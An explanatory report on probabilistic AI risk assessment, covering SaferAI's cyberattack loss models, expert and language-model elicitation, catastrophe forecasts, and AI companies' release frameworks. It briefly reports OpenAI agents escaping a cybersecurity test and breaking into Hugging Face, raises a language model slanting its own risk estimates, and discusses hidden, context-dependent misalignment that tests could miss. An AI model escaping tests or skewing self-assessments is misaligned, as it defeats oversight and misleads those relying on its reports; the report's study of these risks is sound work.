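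The fifth step was to ask experts how much AI changes each factor. A typical question was how likely a certain kind of attacker would be to complete a particular step with an AI model that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty. SaferAI approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each question they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those values. They discussed their answers in a workshop run by superforecasters and then answered again on their own. They covered one scenario, in which a ransomware gang attacks small businesses. It has ten factors, each estimated at five levels of difficulty, so a full set was 50 estimates per expert. The exercise cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks.

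Finally, a computer combined the experts' answers by Monte Carlo simulation. It fitted a probability distribution to each answer, then repeatedly picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplied the values. The results form a spread of possible losses. The factors are arranged in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables depend on which, so a user can change the benchmark score and see the losses change.

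An invented example shows how the multiplication behaves:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 | 1.5 times | 27% |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 times | 27% |
| Probability of success | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.67 times | 34% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 times | 12% |
| Expected loss per year | $120 million | $540 million | 4.5 times | 100% |

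The loss grows four and a half times, although no single factor doubles. The last column uses SaferAI's method to attribute a share of the increase to each factor, dividing the logarithm of that factor's increase by the logarithm of the total increase. Errors in the factor estimates multiply in the same way.

### Nine experts and a language model

Asking nine experts about all nine scenarios would have taken far more time and money, so SaferAI consulted them on only one. For the other eight, it instructed a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as each of five different security specialists. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

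The human experts expected losses to rise with AI's abilities, and they were less certain about the losses from more capable AI. They had seen what the AI of late 2025 could do, but had to guess the effects of a system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps because a probability can't go above 1.

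The experts' estimates also rose more steeply with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores. This may be because BountyBench's tasks are closer to real attacks and so more informative to experts, or because the five tasks chosen from it covered a wider range of difficulty. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

Murray and colleagues looked for signs of overconfidence by checking whether experts gave wider ranges when they were further from the group's average, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. The simulation still weighted all nine experts equally. The check compares the experts with one another, so it can't show whether they were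 right, which the seed questions in Cooke's method are meant to test.

On the one scenario that both groups estimated, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying two factors that are each 70% too low gives a product 11 times too low, and in some cases the human experts' estimates of the increase in total losses were more than ten times larger than the model's. The five imitation specialists also agreed with one another more than the real ones did, as one would expect from five copies of the same model. The language model sometimes estimated that a more capable AI would help attackers less than a weaker one, although it had been told that the more capable AI could do everything the weaker one could.

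The AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. No level of attacker consistently gained the most, and none of the four factors was the main cause in every scenario. But eight of the nine results are a language model's estimates, and SaferAI had already dropped scenarios in which it expected AI to make little difference. The proportion of scenarios with increased losses is therefore weak evidence about cyberattacks in general.

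The two exceptions were espionage and ransomware against large companies, where the estimates fell. The language model argued that current AI would hinder such skilled attackers. Part of the fall, though, probably comes from the way it drew its ranges. For quantities, the simulation uses a distribution whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose the baseline damage has a lowest value of $0.5 million, a most likely value of $1 million and a highest value of $20 million. Its mean is about $4.1 million. If the language model then gives $0.5 million, $1.2 million and $2 million for these values, the most likely damage rises by 20% but the mean falls by 70%, to $1.2 million. Murray and colleagues found that the language model often replaced wide, skewed baseline ranges with narrow, symmetric ones.

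In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) raise a deeper problem with such estimators. A language model that judges the danger of language models is closely related to what it is judging, and a capable one might recognise the exercise and slant its answers. The researchers would still like the idea tested, because people who know both AI and the relevant field are scarce and expensive.

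Murray and colleagues warn against basing decisions directly on these figures without further validation. They think the figures are more useful for comparisons, such as choosing which step of an attack to defend against first. As with the NRC's before-and-after figures, errors cancel in a comparison only if they affect both sides equally. The language model underestimated quantities much more than probabilities, so a scenario in which AI mainly increases the number of attacks could look too safe beside one in which AI mainly makes each attack more likely to work.

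The risk models also assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI and that defenders change nothing. They would therefore give the same loss for a model behind strong filters as for one whose weights anyone can download. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards, but they left this out because determined attackers could get past most safeguards at the time. A company choosing between a closed and an open release would have to supply its own estimate of this probability, which is the most important number for that decision.

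### Fifty narrow questions or one broad one

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, challenged the whole approach in a public exchange with SaferAI. Roger suspected that it would be more accurate to show security experts the new AI model, describe everything it can do, and ask them for the median annual damage. The experts would then have far more information than two benchmark scores. Roger still wanted them to explain their reasoning, with calculations if they liked, so that others could check it.

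SaferAI replied that its experts found narrow questions easier to think about and easier to agree on. It cited a textbook on elicitation that refers to three studies from 1988 to 1996 in which splitting a question gave better answers. But it conceded that combining the answers might undo any gains on the individual questions. It also argued that a single total doesn't show where the risk comes from, so a company couldn't use it to decide which safeguard to improve.

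Roger thought easy agreement was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree on every narrow question but still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how to combine the answers. The organisers then hide that disagreement by choosing a structure that most of the experts might reject. Suppose two experts agree that a new AI model would quadruple losses if defences stayed as they are. One expects companies to respond and bring losses back to their current level, while the other expects them to respond too slowly. A risk model with fixed defences would give a fourfold increase with a narrow range, although the experts' forecasts differ by a factor of four.

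SaferAI answered that experts who disagree about an overall estimate may have different scenarios in mind, and that narrow questions prevent this. It admitted that letting experts bring their own scenarios might also help, because the result averages over many assumptions. It said it had not tested which effect was larger.

Roger's more serious objection was that the formula leaves out several considerations, any of which could change the answer enormously. If attacks become very profitable, criminals will launch many more of them. If losses mount, companies will spend more on defence and governments may step in. The easiest targets may already have been robbed. Defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own software, and AI may make new kinds of attack possible. An expert who estimates the total directly can allow for all this, at least roughly. Roger thought nuclear power was a poor precedent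 for the same reason, because the structure of a reactor model reflects far more knowledge of how the plant works than multiplying attackers by attempts by damage reflects of how attacks work.

SaferAI accepted that assuming fixed defences was probably the biggest weakness of its models, and that treating the factors as independent was a limitation. Expected losses are higher when factors tend to rise and fall together. If the number of attacks and the damage per attack each have an even chance of doubling or halving, the expected loss is about 1.6 times today's when they move independently and 2.1 times when they move together. Drawing all the values in one run from the same expert captures some of this effect, because a pessimist's high estimates are multiplied together. Modelling the links properly would need more estimates. Jackson and colleagues' workshop paper counts 10 possible pairs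 among five factors and 45 among ten. SaferAI doubted that experts could estimate these links well enough to improve the model.

Roger's argument seems stronger on omissions, because answering 50 narrow questions carefully won't add a consideration that none of them covers. The earlier experiments on splitting questions don't help much here, because they tested whether people estimate the pieces well, not whether somebody had chosen the right pieces. But direct estimates have weaknesses too. Nobody could see what NASA's direct estimate of the total, 1 in 100,000, had left out. If experts gave both kinds of estimate and the two differed by a factor of ten, somebody would at least have to explain why. SaferAI said it would like to ask for both and use the broad answers to find faults in the narrow model, but it had not yet had the time or money to do so.

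### Wider coverage and live updating

SaferAI models a few scenarios in detail. The adaptation of PRA by Wisakanto and colleagues tries instead to cover as many dangers as possible. An assessor works through a list of an AI system's abilities, its knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. For each, the assessor asks what might go wrong if the system performs well and if it performs badly, then traces paths forward from the system to the harm and backward from the harm to the system. A workbook collects the results in a report card. Murray and colleagues, in the methodology paper, give its formula for likelihood as

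P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

This approach is more likely to find a danger missing from SaferAI's nine scenarios, though Murray and colleagues warn that the choice of scenarios could become overwhelming. It is also less precise. If the band for each of the three terms spans a factor of ten, their product could lie anywhere in a range spanning a factor of 1,000. That may be precise enough to decide what to investigate next, but often not to compare a risk with a fixed limit.

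*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes setting a fixed limit on a probability that a Bayesian network can calculate and keep up to date. In an invented example, deployment would pause if the probability that AI doubles phishing losses within a year rose above 10%. SaferAI also uses a Bayesian network, but a simple one in which benchmark scores feed into a chain of steps. The proposed networks would also include defences and safeguards as variables.

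They would also combine opinion with data by treating an expert's estimate as a small set of observations. Suppose an expert puts an attack's chance of success at 10%, and the modeller decides that this opinion is worth 20 cases. It then counts as 2 successes in 20 attempts. If investigators later record 9 successes in 30 real attempts, the updated estimate is 11 in 50, or 22%. The expert's influence shrinks as evidence comes in, but the modeller still has to judge how many cases the opinion is worth.

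In such a network, a variable that depends on ten yes-or-no variables may need 1,024 separate probabilities, one for each combination. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders reacting to each other. This interaction was one of the things Roger found missing from SaferAI's models.

### Putting the method to use

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies SaferAI's method to the question of how a company should release a model. It adds an exposure factor, which is 1 when anyone can use the model through the company's servers, lower when only vetted users can, and possibly higher than 1 when the weights are public. Starting from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, it estimates that giving the public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would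 add about $68 billion a year. To keep the added cost under $1 billion a year, the company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public access would give them.

These numbers are illustrative. The authors guessed the attack volumes, success rates and exposure factors, and adjusted the details of the baseline until it added up to $500 billion. They also skipped the Monte Carlo step, so the $68 billion estimate has no uncertainty range. They put most weight on a simpler finding, that public access would exceed the $1 billion mark even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year. But $1 billion is 0.2% of $500 billion, and almost any model that gave criminals some real help would exceed it, so the finding does little to separate dangerous models from ordinary ones.

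Anterola and colleagues proposed a capability threshold that would trigger extra safeguards once a model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network even once within a fixed computing budget. No model had done so before 2026, when GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. They say this threshold would stand even if the dollar figures changed. The risk calculation helped explain why the threshold mattered, but applying it requires only the test result.

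For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too limited to support any numerical estimate. Existing tests mostly measure whether AI helps with information and planning, but much of the difficulty is in physical work and hands-on skill, for which there are few agreed tests. Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also produce a result that is easily misread. Suppose AI raises the chance of getting the planning right from 0.1 to 0.5, and everything else has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The overall chance rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000. Readers could focus on either the low probability or the fivefold increase, and judging which matters more requires estimates of the number of attempts and the harm.

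Trials with human volunteers could replace some of the guesses. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for a dangerous piece of laboratory work, with help from either Beam, a new AI model, or Kimi K3, an existing one. An expert graded the plans. The developer concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but acknowledged that the sample was small and included an outlier. It used the result as one input to its assessment of how much risk Beam's release would add. Such a trial could easily miss a real effect. Because every participant had an AI model, the comparison shows at most whether Beam helped more than Kimi K3, not how much either helped compared with having no AI.

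Loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction, is even harder to model, because there are no past cases and no shared catalogue of steps like the one for cyberattacks. SaferAI told Roger that it was taking a more qualitative approach to that risk.

### Checking the models against events

People who developed SaferAI's method, the PRA adaptation and the Bayesian-network thresholds all helped write the workshop paper, and they agree that such models have been checked very little. The standard test of a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happened. There are no AI catastrophes to compare with, and Jackson and colleagues note that even records of ordinary cyberattacks are poor and seldom show what part AI played. When SaferAI presented its models, it had not yet compared them with real incidents. It had asked experts to review the inputs and had compared the language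 model's answers with human ones, but these checks test agreement rather than accuracy. The proposal for Bayesian-network thresholds lists several tests but leaves them to future research. One is to give a network only the information available before a known attack and see whether it predicts the attack.

Cyber losses should be the easiest place to start checking predictions against outcomes. Murray and colleagues, in the methodology paper, say that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, its makers can look for the mistake. Smaller effects would be harder to detect. The $500 billion estimate has a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so an extra $68 billion could go unnoticed within that range. A yearly series from one source would show trends better, but the FBI's, for example, covers only the losses that victims report, which came to $16.6 billion in 2024.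 Since the models assume full access and unchanged defences, their makers could also always attribute a failed prediction to safeguards or better defences, and they might be right.

The workshop paper therefore suggests checking each part of a risk model separately. If a model assumes that AI doubles a novice's chance of completing some step, researchers can measure how often volunteers complete it with and without the AI. They can also vary each input to see which ones change the risk estimate most. Jackson and colleagues want modellers to write down the assumption behind every number and revise the model whenever an assumption fails, for instance when a much stronger AI system appears.

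In SaferAI's study, the AI of late 2025 solved 55% of Cybench, and an AI that could solve all of it was still hypothetical. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues put the best score at about 93%. They left Cybench out of their own analysis because it had become too easy, but still considered BountyBench hard enough to use. The experts' estimates for an AI that solves all of Cybench now apply to existing systems, so somebody could begin comparing those estimates with actual ransomware losses.

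## Surveys and forecasts of AI risk

Fabien Roger wanted SaferAI to ask experts directly for the total harm instead of multiplying dozens of smaller estimates. Several research groups have done something similar for AI as a whole. Their figures for the chance of a catastrophe by about 2030 range from 0.3% to over 20%, mainly because the groups defined "catastrophe" differently, but some disagreement would remain even with a shared definition. Even an accurate figure would be of limited use in deciding whether to release a model, because it covers the risk from all AI over several years, not how much that model changes the risk.

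### The Delphi study

A Delphi study is a survey in rounds, in which participants answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran one with 272 AI experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. The study grouped AI risks into 24 categories, and participants rated only those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each category. For each one, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm in the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy.

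If companies and governments took no further measures against AI risks, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These were among the highest:

| Risk | No further measures | With cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
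| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% |

Even with cost-effective measures, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left "cost-effective measures" vague, so participants may have imagined different ones.

The researchers warn in their press release (GlobeNewswire, 2026) against combining these figures into an overall risk. Eighteen risks of 10% add up to 180%, which can't be a probability. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks were independent, and 10% if all 18 were the same disaster under different names. The categories overlap, since an AI-designed bioweapon belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The study can't narrow this range because the researchers never asked for the chance of at least one catastrophe.

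Axios, in *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), said the experts saw a 20% chance of AI acquiring dangerous weapons abilities or doing enough damage to kill millions of people. But under Saeri and colleagues' threshold of $100 billion, financial losses alone could qualify as a catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues' illustrative estimate is that public access to one very capable model would add $68 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. If losses accumulate over the five-year period, they would pass the threshold in under two years. Saeri and colleagues had first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some AI risks already cost more than that each year.

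The sample may also lean toward people who worry about AI. Of the 826 people the team invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey, and other participants volunteered. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, points out that nuclear power and aviation would treat a 10% risk of catastrophe as intolerable. The comparison is somewhat inexact, because limits in those industries apply to individual reactors or aircraft, while the Delphi figures cover everything anyone does with AI.

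### Forecasts of a much larger catastrophe

In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting panels and tournaments, asked AI experts in May and June 2026 for the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity, or over 800 million people, within a five-year period. The median expert said 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. These figures were 0.08% and 1% if AI progressed slowly and remained a capable assistant, and 1% and 5% if by 2030 it could match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

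The same experts also estimated the risk of a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. They gave it a 62% chance of happening by 2050, and a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031 if it happened at all. Together these answers imply a chance of about 15% by 2031, roughly fifty times their figure for the larger catastrophe by 2030. Because the same people answered both questions in the same survey, nearly all of this difference comes from how the events were defined.

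In September 2026 the institute began asking language models for forecasts too. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports median forecasts of 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050 from four models, including GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web and writes a short rationale, and the exercise runs weekly.

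One model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark that July, but a benchmark can only score questions whose answers are known. The models can also find the human panel's forecasts online, so agreement with the panel is weak confirmation. Their main advantage is that they can answer many questions without fatigue. A model's forecast of a catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42 under the assumption that AI would advance faster over the next six months than the model had rated likely.

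### How much of the gap is disagreement

People at AI companies have given much higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

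| Who | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi experts | A million deaths, $100 billion or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities alone | To 2030 | 21.5% |
| Institute's experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion | To 2031 | About 15% |
| Institute's experts | Over 10% of humanity dead | To 2030; to 2050 | 0.3%; 2% |
| Four language models | At least 10% of humanity dead | To 2030; to 2050 | 0.47%; 6% |
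| Hubinger | All humans dead | To about 2036 | Over 10% |
| Amodei | All humans dead | Next few decades | 25% |

Different definitions explain most of the difference between 21.5% and 0.3%, but they can't explain the gap between Hubinger's figure and the expert panel's. Anything that kills everyone also kills more than a tenth of humanity, so extinction can't be more likely than the loss of a tenth. Yet Hubinger gives extinction by 2036 at least five times the probability that the panel gives the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2050.

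In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute's project *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to study the causes of such disagreements. At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause extinction or an almost permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

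The two groups' estimates were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and added outcomes such as a halved population or widespread misery. The worried group then put the risk at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. They differed mainly about timing. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. They still disagreed about the risk this century, which is what matters to someone deciding on a release now. Of the questions found that would be settled by 2030, the best was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

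They may still have agreed more about policy than their figures suggest. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

### Forecasts that events have tested

The institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, linked a risk estimate to particular AI abilities. The institute asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether or not they used AI. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about fixing problems in virus experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found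 that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it.

Forecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament made similar mistakes. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, of this happening when it did.

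In a laboratory trial, forecasters made the opposite error. A nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, some with only the internet and others with language models as well. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict the results. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with language models to finish all three main tasks, but only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. If the groups were about equal in size, four people with language models finished and five without, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Superforecasters' predictions were the most accurate and virologists' the least, although the difference could be due to chance.

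After learning the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They gave the 0.3% estimate after AI had already passed the virology test that a different group had forecast would raise the risk to 1.5%. The two groups answered slightly different questions, so this is not a strict test of the earlier forecast, but it suggests that a company shouldn't multiply its risk estimate by five just because a model has passed the test. The forecasters also disagreed widely, with the middle half of their first estimates running from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

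### The case against extinction probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They reposted their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, in October 2026 because they thought the estimates had gained influence without becoming more rigorous.

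An insurer can justify its estimate of a driver's accident risk with records of similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no such reference class. People have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think neither helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids larger than any on record by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts with the help of physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgement, which others can trust only if the forecaster has a good record on similar questions.

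Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no realistic track record could show that a forecaster is skilled at estimating such small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster always gives an event's true probability, and a more cautious one does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred. On a standard scoring rule, the cautious forecaster loses about 0.01 points on each of those events, or 0.0001 points averaged over all events. Scores vary by about 0.3 points from one event to the next by chance, so it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell which forecaster was better.

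That number is so high partly because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out and about 100,000 questions would be enough, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. Someone could conceivably run such a test, but it would not show that the skill carries over to forecasting extinction. Distinguishing a probability of one in a million from one in 10,000 would also take far more questions.

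They also suspect that the estimates are too high, since people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to study it. They leave aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict other people's freedom.

Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel, and both he and Kapoor think forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects can be useful, because forecasters can build a track record on such questions. They also accept that extinction forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A company that used one in a release decision would not violate their principle about state power, but it would still be unable to check the figure.

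Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus and previously at the institute, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and Hickman asks by how much. Hickman also sees value in how a forecast changes over time. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion, while commentators were still contradicting each other. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this example, since wars have precedents.

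Hickman suggests giving more weight to people who have predicted AI progress well. The Forecasting Research Institute tested a version of this idea on the 38 settled questions from its 2022 tournament, and found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their views on long-term risk. For now, a good short-term record doesn't show whose extinction estimate to believe. Hickman is more convincing on which events should change people's minds. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million and someone who puts it at 10% can both say how much a crippling AI cyberattack would raise their estimate, which gives them something to watch for.

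### From the world to one model

A release decision should depend on how much risk the model adds. The expert panel's estimate of 0.3% by 2030 doesn't measure this, even if it is exactly right. If ten companies are about to offer equally capable models, withholding one might lower the risk only to 0.29%. But if the model is the first with some dangerous ability and the company plans to publish its weights, withholding it might remove most of the risk for a while.

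A risk forecast can also be low because forecasters expect people to act to prevent the harm. A reader's comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay uses an asteroid as an example. If everyone is sure that engineers would deflect it, the chance of a collision is close to zero, but the deflection is still necessary. The institute's experts gave a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A company that cited their 0.3% forecast as a reason to release a dangerous model might be relying on restraint that the experts had already assumed.

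Forecasts are more useful when they are conditional on a stated AI ability or safeguard. In the 2025 biorisk study, the median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders. This is a reason to invest in both measures, but it doesn't show how much one company would reduce the risk by protecting its own model.

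*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* comes closer to what a company needs. It supposes that AI increases the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year, a loss valued at about $100 billion. If a single release had this effect, its benefits would have to exceed $100 billion a year to justify it. The company would still have to find out whether its model gives that much help, and whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

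A company could ask a panel that has seen the model's test results to estimate the chance of a defined harm if the company releases the model now and if it waits six months. Errors that affect both estimates equally would cancel out when the company compares them, as in the NRC's before-and-after comparisons.

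## How AI companies have decided

AI companies rarely publish a probability that a release will cause a defined harm. Under their frameworks, company staff decide, mostly by judgement, whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability and, if so, whether the safeguards are good enough. The closest thing to a probabilistic risk assessment is Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, which multiplies and adds terms but expresses them in words such as "low" instead of numbers. The record of these decisions is short and comes largely from the companies. It shows that judgement can stop a release without a numerical risk estimate. It also includes a case in which a company rated a risk "very low" while a filter against biological misuse had been off for some users for nine months.

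### What the frameworks ask for

A typical framework sets capability thresholds in advance, lists the safeguards that each one triggers, and specifies who must approve going ahead. OpenAI applied such a threshold to its GPT-6 Astra model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. A safety overview from OpenAI lists further measures, including tighter isolation, monitoring of the model's written reasoning as well as its actions, and an alignment test that could block internal use. Failing to show that Astra was safe was enough to trigger precautions, whereas the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch were expected to prove that it was unsafe.

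Companies can still judge similar evidence differently. OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In its account of the path to Astra, OpenAI says it then paused some training for two weeks, held back certain larger runs for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August under new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that only days before OpenAI announced a pause, Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Anthropic may have had better safeguards or a lower standard, and outsiders can't tell which without a common measure.

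The newsletter writer thezvi describes the third version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Large advances in capability must pass review by the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to choose the board. Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months. But it can rewrite the policy at any time, and thezvi calls the document a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. The new version dropped Anthropic's promise to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

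Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who wanted to make them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may significantly help people who want to make these weapons but don't meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the new wording, since a company that could never loosen a threshold would probably set it too loose at the start. But changing the threshold as models approach it looks a lot like NASA's decision that a cracked turbine blade had not failed.

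AI companies rarely use numerical criteria to decide whether to release a model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, included two in its risk management framework of August 2025. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests on restricted subjects, such as biological weapons. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true.

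The first limit measures how often refusals fail on a chosen set of requests, which is one input to a fault tree. It doesn't measure how useful the answers are, how many people will ask, or how much harm they could do. It also covers only single attempts, not repeated ones. The second limit is even further from a risk threshold. A model that is dishonest in 49% of the test cases passes, and it is hard to see how anyone could derive a limit of one half from a tolerable level of harm. Both limits do have the advantage of making it clear when a model has failed.

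Anthropic also uses a number in its threshold for automated AI research, which is met if AI has doubled the pace of progress compared with before researchers had its help. The company says its research is significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. This speedup can't be measured directly, and Anthropic's clearest tests have become so easy that they no longer register further gains. Staff therefore have to judge whether the company has passed the threshold.

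### The sum in Anthropic's Risk Report

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the company's models as of 15 July. They include Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable system that Anthropic uses only internally. The release decision for Model 2 was therefore about how extensively Anthropic should use the model in its own work. The report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section is the most similar to a PRA.

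Anthropic defines the risk as the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment that nobody prevents, and divides it into three parts:

R = R(covered) + R(other) + R(engineered).

The first part is accidental misalignment that causes harm through one of eight listed pathways, such as poor work on safety research or interference with government decisions. The second is accidental misalignment that causes harm in any other way, like Kaplan and Garrick's "other" line. The third is misalignment that a person or an AI system builds in on purpose.

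Anthropic then splits the covered risk by kind of misalignment and writes each kind as a product:

R(covered) = Σ Pₖ × Hₖ × Uₖ.

Pₖ is the probability that misalignment of kind k exists, Hₖ is the expected harm if it does, and Uₖ is the fraction of that harm that remains after all efforts to prevent it. "Known" misalignment is any that Anthropic has reason to think its models have. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it would appear across a broad range of inputs, so that tests should reveal it, and "context-dependent" if it appears in such narrow conditions that tests could miss it. Anthropic's claims amount to these ratings:

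| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it exists | Fraction not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with probability | Low |

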